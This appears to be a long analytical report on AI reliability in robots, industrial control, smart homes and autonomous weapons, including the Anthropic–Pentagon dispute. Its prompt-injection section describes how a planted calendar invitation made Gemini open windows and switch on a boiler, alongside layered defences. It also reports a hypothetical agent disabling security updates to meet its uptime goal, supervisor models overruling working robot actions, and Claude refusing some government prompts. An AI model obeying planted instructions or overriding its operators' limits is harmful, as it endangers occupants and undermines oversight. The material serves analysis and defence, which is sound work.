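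Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports that its planning model complies with Gemini's content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it was built from. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that an older version, ER 1.5, also complied well. It lists hate speech, sexual content and the disclosure of personal information as examples of what these policies cover. A buyer can't infer from these results whether a robot will refuse a physically dangerous request, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave.

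ER 1.6 scored only 47.2% on safety instructions, so building on a Gemini model was not enough to make a planner follow physical safety rules. The scores don't show whether robotics training weakened this ability or the base model never had it. For comparison, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark of language models that plan household tasks, in which the most cautious system rejected only 10% of hazardous requests.

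There is less evidence on social biases, but a base model can pass them on to a robot. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt and colleagues tested a simulated robot whose controller used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When told to pick up the block showing a criminal, the robot chose blocks with Black men's faces more often than blocks with white men's, although a photograph of a face can't show whether someone is a criminal. The controller was much simpler than today's VLAs, so the study shows that biases can affect a robot's movements but doesn't show how often they do so now.

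Knowledge, refusals and biases can thus survive training to different degrees in the same robot, so a developer has to test each of them after the last round. More companies now have to do this testing. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* announced that outside developers could train the company's latest models further on their own data. Each version trained this way is a new model, and tests of the original aren't enough to establish how it behaves.

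### Detecting that a robot is failing

A robot that fails at 5% of its steps can still be useful if it detects its failures and tries again. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that monitors video of the robot's work to catch failures so the robot can retry. It identifies when something important happens, such as a cup becoming full, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a kettle pours 50 millilitres a second, an error of that size means pouring about 48 millilitres too much or too little.

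Judging how far a task has progressed is harder for the planner than judging whether an attempt succeeded. The planner placed video frames in the correct one of five stages, from just begun to nearly complete, 57.4% of the time. Utomo reports that it judged success from video with 82.4% accuracy.

An accuracy figure combines missed failures with false alarms, and the two have different consequences. Suppose the planner is right 82.4% of the time both when a step has succeeded and when it has failed. For 1,000 steps, of which 5% fail, the results would be as follows:

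| | Planner reports failure | Planner reports success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 failed steps | 41 | 9 |
| 950 successful steps | 167 | 783 |

Four out of five alarms would be false. If each one called a person, the person would soon stop paying attention, as drivers do with a car that warns too often. But if the robot can simply repeat the step, and false alarms do no harm beyond the lost time, even this detector is valuable. It would raise the success rate per step from 95% to about 98.9%:

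0.95 + 0.05 × 0.824 × 0.95 ≈ 0.989.

A ten-step job would then succeed about 90% of the time instead of 60%. There is no benefit for steps a robot can't repeat, such as setting down a glass that has already broken.

Berman and colleagues tested a detector that can intervene. A language model examined each movement that MolmoAct proposed and could accept, change or replace it. On the standard LIBERO tasks, every language model they tested made the results worse than those of MolmoAct alone, because it overruled movements that would have worked. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models in the study, lowered performance more than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did because it intervened more often than necessary.

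The result changed on the three new tasks, where MolmoAct alone always failed but several models sometimes succeeded. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed MolmoAct's proposals much less often than on familiar tasks, which suggests that they detected its failures. Older Claude models deferred to it about as often as before. A supervisor is therefore most useful in unfamiliar conditions and can do harm in familiar ones, so developers need to measure its effect in both.

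Other monitors check the robot against written rules. Qin and colleagues simulated a separate software layer that approves actions before they start and monitors them as they run. Over 1,000 trials, it blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions in advance, and other designs that check actions beforehand did equally well. When conditions changed after an action had begun, the layer detected 61.3% of the violations, while the other designs detected none. It reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

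A monitor can share a blind spot with the model it checks. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of a pallet that blocks the one camera both use. A second camera in a different place, or a pressure-sensitive floor mat, could detect a person behind the pallet.

Google DeepMind doesn't present its models' ability to detect people as a sufficient safeguard. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the company forbids the use of ER 2 in safety-critical work. For the VLA, it recommends conventional controllers that prevent collisions and limit force, along with safety mechanisms built into the hardware. These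 safeguards work even if the model misinterprets the scene, but they would not prevent harmful actions that involve no collision or excessive force, such as handing a knife to a toddler.

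## Industrial plants and homes: language models connected to equipment

Google DeepMind forbids the use of its robot planner in safety-critical work, and governments give similar advice to operators of power stations, waterworks and factories. These sites depend on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which it wrote with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries. The voluntary guidance advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT settings.

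### What the guidance asks for

CISA's main reason is that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. A language model can fabricate a plausible answer, and an operator who acts on it may damage equipment or create a danger. Other reasons would apply even to a model that never fabricated anything. An AI system may respond too slowly for a process with strict timing. If nobody can trace how it reached a decision, engineers will struggle to correct the fault or satisfy an auditor. Models can also become less accurate when a plant changes its processes, which is a form of distribution shift.

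The guidance allows many uses of AI outside safety decisions. It divides a plant's computers into layers, from sensors and motors at the bottom to office networks at the top. Predictive models typically work in the lower layers, for example by detecting early signs that a machine is wearing out. Language models typically work at the top, on data exported from the plant. CISA prefers that plants export this data without giving outside systems permanent access to the plant. A language model in that position can give bad advice but can't directly operate equipment such as valves.

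People remain responsible for safety, and CISA wants operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. If the AI only makes recommendations, engineers can put them through the plant's usual procedure for approving changes. If it adjusts the controls directly, a problem can grow before anyone notices, so CISA recommends safety thresholds or additional sensors that bring a person in. Staff should also learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses. This is good advice because the check uses information the model didn't have, as the ground-level pictures did when reviewers checked Claude's Mars route.

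Each AI-enabled process also needs a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before the plant switches over, and how to bypass or replace the AI. In a SANS Institute survey, however, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security*). CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills. Conventional automation is therefore probably the more realistic fallback for most plants.

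Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and a plant needs to know about the model to plan a fallback for it. CISA tells buyers to demand details of any AI features and where the models run. Vendors should report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Buyers should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and they should be able to control when its AI features are on.

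In May 2026, CISA and agencies from five countries followed this with advice on AI agents in general. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. In one of its examples, an agent that has to keep a computer system running as much as possible disables security updates because they require a restart, which meets its stated goal but leaves the system open to attack.

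The agencies recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. Otherwise, an agent that mistakes a dangerous action for a routine one would skip the approval. Agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and should be unable to change their own permissions. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives developers who train and test highly capable agents ten more voluntary practices for incidents, including how to shut down unwanted activity.

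### Google's data centre cooling

Learned models can control industrial equipment directly if the surrounding system is strict enough. The best-known example is the cooling of Google's data centres, which uses neural networks, not a language model, to predict temperatures and energy use. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended settings, which operators applied by hand. The operators found this too much work, so a later version, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), controlled the cooling itself.

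Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors and predicts the effects of possible actions. It discards actions it has low confidence in. From the rest, it chooses the action a that solves

minimise predicted energy use(a), subject to the safety constraints.

The system checks the chosen action against a list of limits the operators wrote. The command then goes to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits before carrying it out. Monitoring continues afterwards, and if the AI breaks a safety constraint, the cooling switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can exit AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over gradually so that the settings don't change suddenly.

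The layers catch different mistakes. Suppose the limits allow cooling water between 7 and 15 °C. The checks would reject a command for 20 °C but accept one for 14 °C, even on a day when the servers need colder water. Monitoring would have to catch that error as the temperature rose. A faulty thermometer would be a common-cause failure if the network, the checks and the monitoring all used its readings.

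When the system leaves AI control, it falls back to the kind of automation the industry already uses, so nobody has to run the cooling by hand. CISA recommended much the same arrangement seven years later. Gamble and Gao explain the design but don't report how often the checks rejected a command or how often operators took over.

The safeguards also reduced the energy savings, a trade-off Google accepted when it kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than it might have used. The system still improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. At 30%, removing the same amount of heat takes about 70 units of electricity instead of 100. These figures compare the data centres with their own past performance, so other changes at the sites may have contributed.

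Later projects have reported smaller savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) describes live tests that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained a system on recorded data and then ran it in a working data centre. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites their results. It also notes criticism that Google's earlier claim that the 2016 recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% lacked peer review and could not be reproduced.

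| System | Where it ran | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind, 2018 | Several Google data centres | 12%, rising to about 30% |
| DeepMind, Google and Trane, 2022 | Two commercial sites | About 9% and 13% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | One data centre | 14–21% |

The sites and baselines differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that learned control can save energy outside Google's buildings. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, cites evidence that learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed. It also warns that simplified assumptions about demand can make simulation results look too good.

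A language model could in principle send commands through the same guards, because a limit on water temperature works no matter how the system chose the temperature. Filtering out uncertain actions would be harder with a language model, because the confidence of the most accurate agent in the Princeton study hardly distinguished its successes from its failures. A language model also reads text, which other people could use to influence its commands.

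### How a message can operate a boiler

A home assistant built on a language model can summarise its owner's email and calendar and also turn on the heating. Each ability is fairly safe alone, but together they let a stranger affect what happens in the house by sending a message. In this attack, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that a model will process, such as an email, a document or a calendar invitation, in the hope that the model will follow them.

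The attack works because a language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence includes the developer's rules, the owner's request and the stranger's email, and the model predicts what should come next. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who explains that the model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

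Databases once had a similar weakness, in which attackers typed commands into a form that asked for a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can mark outside text as data and train a model to give it less weight, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes such methods as attempts to add a distinction between data and instructions that the technology lacks. The agency suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders can trick it into using its authority on their behalf.

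In August 2025, security researchers Nassi, Cohen and Yair, from Tel-Aviv University, the Technion and SafeBreach, showed that they could use a calendar invitation to make Google's assistant, Gemini, open windows, switch on a boiler and turn off lights in a real apartment. They could also make Gemini delete calendar events and reveal the user's emails and location.

Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reports that the researchers shared their findings with Google before presenting them. It describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reports that Google said it had fixed the specific flaws, while experts warned that similar ones remained.

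Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published two months before the demonstration, describes the company's general approach. Google trains Gemini on examples of attacks, uses separate classifiers to look for planted instructions, removes suspicious links, asks users to confirm some actions and notifies them about attacks. In a later post, Google wrote that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one can "solve" and move on from.

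### Why this is also a reliability problem

The same failure can happen without an attacker. Ordinary messages often contain instructions meant for people. A plumber's email may ask the customer to turn off the boiler on Thursday morning, and a forwarded recipe may say to heat the oven to 220 °C. If the owner asks only for a summary, a reliable assistant leaves the boiler and the oven alone. An assistant that sometimes acts on such instructions is unpredictable, whatever the sender intended.

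The model is part of the defense against planted instructions. According to SecurityWeek, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on a large set of realistic attacks so that it would ignore such instructions and carry out the user's original request. A different model in the same assistant, with the same permissions, could resist them more or less often.

That resistance is hard to measure because attackers adapt and look for cases that the tests missed. A good score against a fixed list of attacks can therefore be misleading. SecurityWeek reports that when attackers adjusted their methods to the defences of the earlier Gemini 2.0, their success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases.

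Attackers can also try many times. If a model ignored 99.9% of planted instructions and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

An error rate of one in 1,000 offers little protection against someone who can easily send many messages and needs only one to work, though it might be acceptable for misheard requests to turn on a lamp.

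Industrial plants face the same problem if they let a language model both read outside text and control equipment. An agent that processes suppliers' emails and maintenance reports could come across a planted instruction in any of them. CISA's guidance lists prompt injection among the risks of AI in operational technology. CISA also prefers that plants send data out without leaving a permanent way back in, which would limit the damage.

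### Confirmation prompts and limited permissions

A confirmation prompt requires the owner to approve an action before it happens. An owner who asked for a summary of the day's appointments and sees a prompt to open the windows can tell that something has gone wrong. The prompt works best when ordinary software triggers it for every action of a given kind and displays the exact command. If the model controlled when the prompt appeared, or described the action in its own words, a planted instruction could influence the prompt too.

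Frequent prompts become less useful because people start approving them without reading them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model follows a planted instruction once in 100 attempts and the owner approves half of all prompts without looking. The unwanted action then happens once in 200 attempts, so the prompt only halves the risk. Owners are more likely to read prompts that appear only for the few actions that could do serious harm.

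Taking away a permission is more effective, because no message can make the assistant unlock the front door if it has no way to do so. According to a Google help page quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Gemini could control lights, heating, window coverings and appliances but could not perform some actions on locks, doors, gates, garage doors and cameras. For those actions, it gave the user a link to a separate app.

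These limits depend on someone listing the right devices. The demonstration involved a boiler, lights and windows, and none of these are on that list of security devices. An open ground-floor window can let in a burglar as easily as an unlocked door, and a boiler that runs while the owner is away wastes fuel. A better list would be based on what each action could lead to, such as giving a burglar a way in, as well as on the type of device.

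Permissions can also depend on what the assistant has just processed. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance suggests giving agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In a home, the reader could process messages, and only the actuator, which would never receive them, could control devices. Some useful requests need both, such as warming the apartment before guests arrive. The reader could then pass on only an arrival time, and a short program could check that the time is valid and keep the temperature between, say, 16 and 22 °C. An instruction planted in a message could still make the heating come on at the wrong hour, but it couldn't open a window. If the reader passed on a written summary instead, the summary could include the planted instruction.

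In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals much the same advice as organisations, which was to limit agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve the agents' actions. But a household has no control room or engineers, so the owner may be asleep or out when an action needs approval. Safe default settings therefore matter more in a home.

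None of these measures removes the risk completely. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC official argues that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. The help page that Willison quoted similarly warned users not to rely on Gemini for requests that could cause injury if they fail to start or stop.

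## Autonomous weapons: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over reliability

Anthropic, like Google, has warned against relying on its model where a failure could injure people. In February 2026, during a dispute with the US military, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon banned Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, and the two sides have been in court since.

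### What the Pentagon's own rules require

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, permits autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by its operator is semi-autonomous, but a drone sent to find and attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

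Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons more narrowly, as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". A drone that picks its own targets while an officer watches and can stop it is autonomous under the directive, but perhaps not under Amodei's definition.

The directive's best-known rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the directive doesn't explain what level is appropriate. CNAS (2023), a security think tank, calls the phrase central to the US position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The wording could cover both a person who approves every shot and a commander who decides only where and when to release the weapon.

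Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commanders intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. After any software change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent, but the waiver doesn't cover the testing duties.

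A simple guard can enforce some of these limits. A clock and a satellite navigation receiver can check whether a weapon is within its permitted time and area, whichever model is choosing the targets, although an enemy may jam or fake the navigation signal. Determining whether a man in a field is carrying a rifle or a shovel is beyond any simple guard. The fallback state also depends on the weapon's job. Holding fire is usually safe for a drone that hunts tanks, but it could be fatal for a ship under missile attack. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects such as incoming missiles, not at people.

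The directive requires the military to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack, to "acceptable levels", but it sets no maximum failure rate. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one attack in 1,000 goes wrong takes 3,000 realistic trials without an error. Anthropic has to train each new Claude as a complete replacement for the old one, so much of that testing would have to start again with every version. An enemy who changes tactics would also weaken the evidence, because the trials would no longer resemble real use.

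### Anthropic's refusal

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin sets out many facts that neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic considered such surveillance a threat to civil liberties that existing law doesn't address.

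Amodei called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracies and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he objected that current models make too many mistakes, that without proper oversight fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but it had not accepted. In a January email to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

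Anthropic is better placed than anyone else to know how Claude fails, but Amodei's public statement gives no failure rate, so outsiders can't check his conclusion. Tests of general-purpose models support it. These models have misread their surroundings when controlling robots, and their stated confidence only weakly predicts whether they will fail, so a weapon built on one might not refer a decision to an operator when it should. But none of those tests involved weapons, and a model trained specifically to recognise military targets might perform quite differently.

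On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the military. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

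Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, while Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026). A press report quoted an internal memo in which Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, so this is not an independent assessment. Hegseth's order covers all AI contracts, so other suppliers face the same clause. Accepting the clause commits a company to permit lawful uses, but doesn't mean the company considers its model reliable enough for each of them.

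"Any lawful use" could include autonomous weapons, since the directive permits them. Testing and review would still be required, but only by department policy, which the Pentagon can revise. A restriction in Anthropic's contract would have remained in force even if that policy changed, which gave Anthropic a reason to insist on it and the Pentagon a reason to reject it.

### Who can switch the model off

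The Pentagon has a serious argument that does not depend on Claude's error rate. The military is responsible for what its weapons do, and it has its own lawyers, testers and rules of engagement. If commanders plan an operation around a model, they need to know it will carry out lawful orders. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank allied with the administration, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

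Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its restrictions if officials called the company in real time. A crew with one minute's warning of a missile would not have time to call. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, Michael doubted that the company would keep its software working.

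Lin found little support for the most alarming of these fears. After supplying the model, Anthropic has no access to it on the Pentagon's systems. It can't enforce its usage policy by technical means and depends on the customer to comply. Before the ban, Amodei had also confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question. Based on the evidence in the two court cases, Anthropic's powers were roughly as follows.

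| Action | Could Anthropic do it? |
|---|---|
| Read the Pentagon's prompts | No |
| Change or switch off a deployed Claude | No |
| Train a new version to refuse certain tasks | Yes, but the Pentagon tests each version before approving it |
| Stop supplying new versions | Yes, unless a contract or the law compels it to continue |

The third and fourth rows are the stronger part of the Pentagon's case. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the court, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped to resolve the problem. For the user, an unexpected refusal is a reliability failure, even when the supplier means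 well. If Anthropic withdrew, a deployed model would keep running but gradually fall behind newer ones. Replacing it also takes time; the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic's lack of access means that it can't switch Claude off during a battle, but also that it can't see whether Claude is making mistakes there. A safety case would need evidence from both Anthropic's tests and the Pentagon's use of the model, so neither will have all of it unless they share what they know.

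### An argument that supports both sides

Government lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, the Associated Press reports. Two of the three appeals judges had raised similar concerns at a hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

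They offered this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it distrusts. But it also supports Amodei's refusal, because a model that the Pentagon can't evaluate is poorly suited to choosing targets. It would be hard to show that a weapon built on such a model satisfied the directive's testing rules.

The Pentagon has a partial answer, because it could consistently trust its tests to measure errors while doubting their ability to detect sabotage. Ordinary tests can estimate how often a model makes unintentional errors, but they could easily miss behaviour that a supplier had deliberately hidden, which might appear only in a rare situation that nobody tried. This answer holds only if the tests resemble the battlefield, where decoys, false signals and "unanticipated situations" are to be expected, according to the directive itself.

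The government also conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other black-box model. Replacing Claude therefore settles the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic but improves reliability only if the replacement makes fewer mistakes.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and different courts review decisions under each. The first concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled that openly insisting on contract terms did not make Anthropic such a risk. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had skipped required procedures. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because Michael had emailed Amodei a day after the formal designation saying they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin added that the Pentagon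 could still choose another supplier.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the ban under this law by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that a bad motive is not required. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology industry group, opposes the ruling.

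Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. The majority also disagreed with Lin about the Pentagon's motive, finding that it had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

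Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as applying to deceptive, subversive acts and not to a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being designated a threat.

The ban under the 2018 law remains in force. In March, Amodei argued that the designation covers only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts (*Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of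 War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, but the outcome could affect what suppliers are willing to say about reliability. Suppliers often state what their products aren't fit for, as Google DeepMind does for its robot planner. If a company can lose its government business for enforcing such a limit, other suppliers have a reason to accept the work and not disclose their doubts.

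A supplier could instead warn the military by sharing its test results and leave the decision to commanders, so that the supplier has no veto. But this protects people only if commanders act on the warning, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that endangers troops and civilians.

### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, a day after Trump's order, while the Pentagon was still phasing Claude out. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

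Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Anthropic may be unable to find out by itself because, according to Lin's order, it can't see how the military uses its model. The Next Web also reports that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and the military has said the same, according to Fox News.

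Nobody has established publicly whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude handled any of the information, or what the person who approved the strike saw. The strike is therefore not evidence that Claude failed, and we can infer nothing from it about the error rate of autonomous weapons.

Both sides' rules largely left alone the use of AI to advise people who choose targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so software that recommends targets to people may fall outside it. Anthropic's restrictions permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, and Amodei's February statement listed operational planning among the military's uses of Claude. If a person approves targets on a model's advice, the safeguard against the model's errors is that person's judgement.

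A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This doesn't mean that each target received only 86 seconds of attention, because many people can work at once and planners may have prepared targets before the war. At ten minutes each, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours of work, which 21 people could do in eight-hour shifts. What matters is how many errors they catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the proposed targets are wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors, the number of wrong strikes is

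1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

If reviewers are rushed and catch only half of the errors, five remain. They may also catch fewer errors as the software improves, since people tend to stop checking automation that is usually right.

More time for review would not be enough if the intelligence is out of date. A reviewer who checks a proposed target against the same old records the software used will probably agree with the software, however long the check takes. This would be a common-cause failure, in which the same outdated records mislead both the software and the reviewer. Like the reviewers of Claude's Mars route, a reviewer of targets needs separate information, and it has to be recent, such as a new image that shows children in a playground.

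A guard could enforce this without relying on the model's judgement. It could block any target whose latest image is older than a set number of days, or that is close to a school or hospital on a regularly updated map, until a named officer has examined new evidence. Such a rule would slow the approval of some legitimate targets, and it would still miss a school that was neither on the map nor recognisable in the new image.

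## Choosing the base model: what guards cannot cover

A limit on a satellite's wheel speed and a rule that blocks targets with outdated images both work whichever model sends the commands. If every hazard had a guard like these, a company's choice of base model would hardly matter. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the strongest case for relying on such guards in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Because nobody fully understands a large learned model, they would rely on it as little as possible and trust simpler guards that engineers can analyse.

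Understanding a component also lets the same amount of testing support a longer period of service. Without that understanding, n failure-free hours justify only even odds of another n. But if engineers are already 95% confident, from the design and their analysis of it, that the system contains no dangerous faults, the same n hours make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Ten thousand failure-free hours of testing would then support about 100,000 hours of service, which could be enough for the first few machines in their first year. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this reasoning can be applied to learned components, because the prior confidence has to come from understanding.

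### Guards that need AI to see

Bloomfield and Rushby also raise the main difficulty with their own proposal. A guard needs information about its surroundings to check a command. For an unmanned aircraft that has to stay within a block of airspace, a conventional navigation system provides that information. A self-driving car's guard needs the positions of pedestrians, which only learned perception can provide in any detail. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the guard treats the road as empty and approves the command.

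In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with her bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching her label among vehicle, unspecified object, bicycle and unknown, and never worked out where she was heading. A guard that relied on those labels would have inherited the same errors. Developers now have better ways to combine sensors, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby, nobody knows how to provide assurance for these methods.

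They compare several ways of arranging a model and its guards.

| Arrangement | Bloomfield and Rushby's judgement |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and learned actions, no guard | Not assured |
| Guard that checks actions against the model's own picture of the world | Not assurable, because the picture may be wrong |
| Guard with a second learned picture of its own | Not assurable, because the guard's picture may be the wrong one |
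| Two different perception systems that feed one picture | Weakly assured |
| Simple backup guard that senses the world without AI | Assurable, but its interventions may be crude |

A simple backup for a car might be a radar connected to the emergency brake. It would prevent some collisions with obstacles ahead, but many of the 37 categories in a US study of 5.9 million crashes by human drivers don't involve an obstacle in front. A radar also would not have kept Waymo's cars from passing school buses. If the backup braked hard for every cardboard box, it would annoy passengers and endanger the cars behind.

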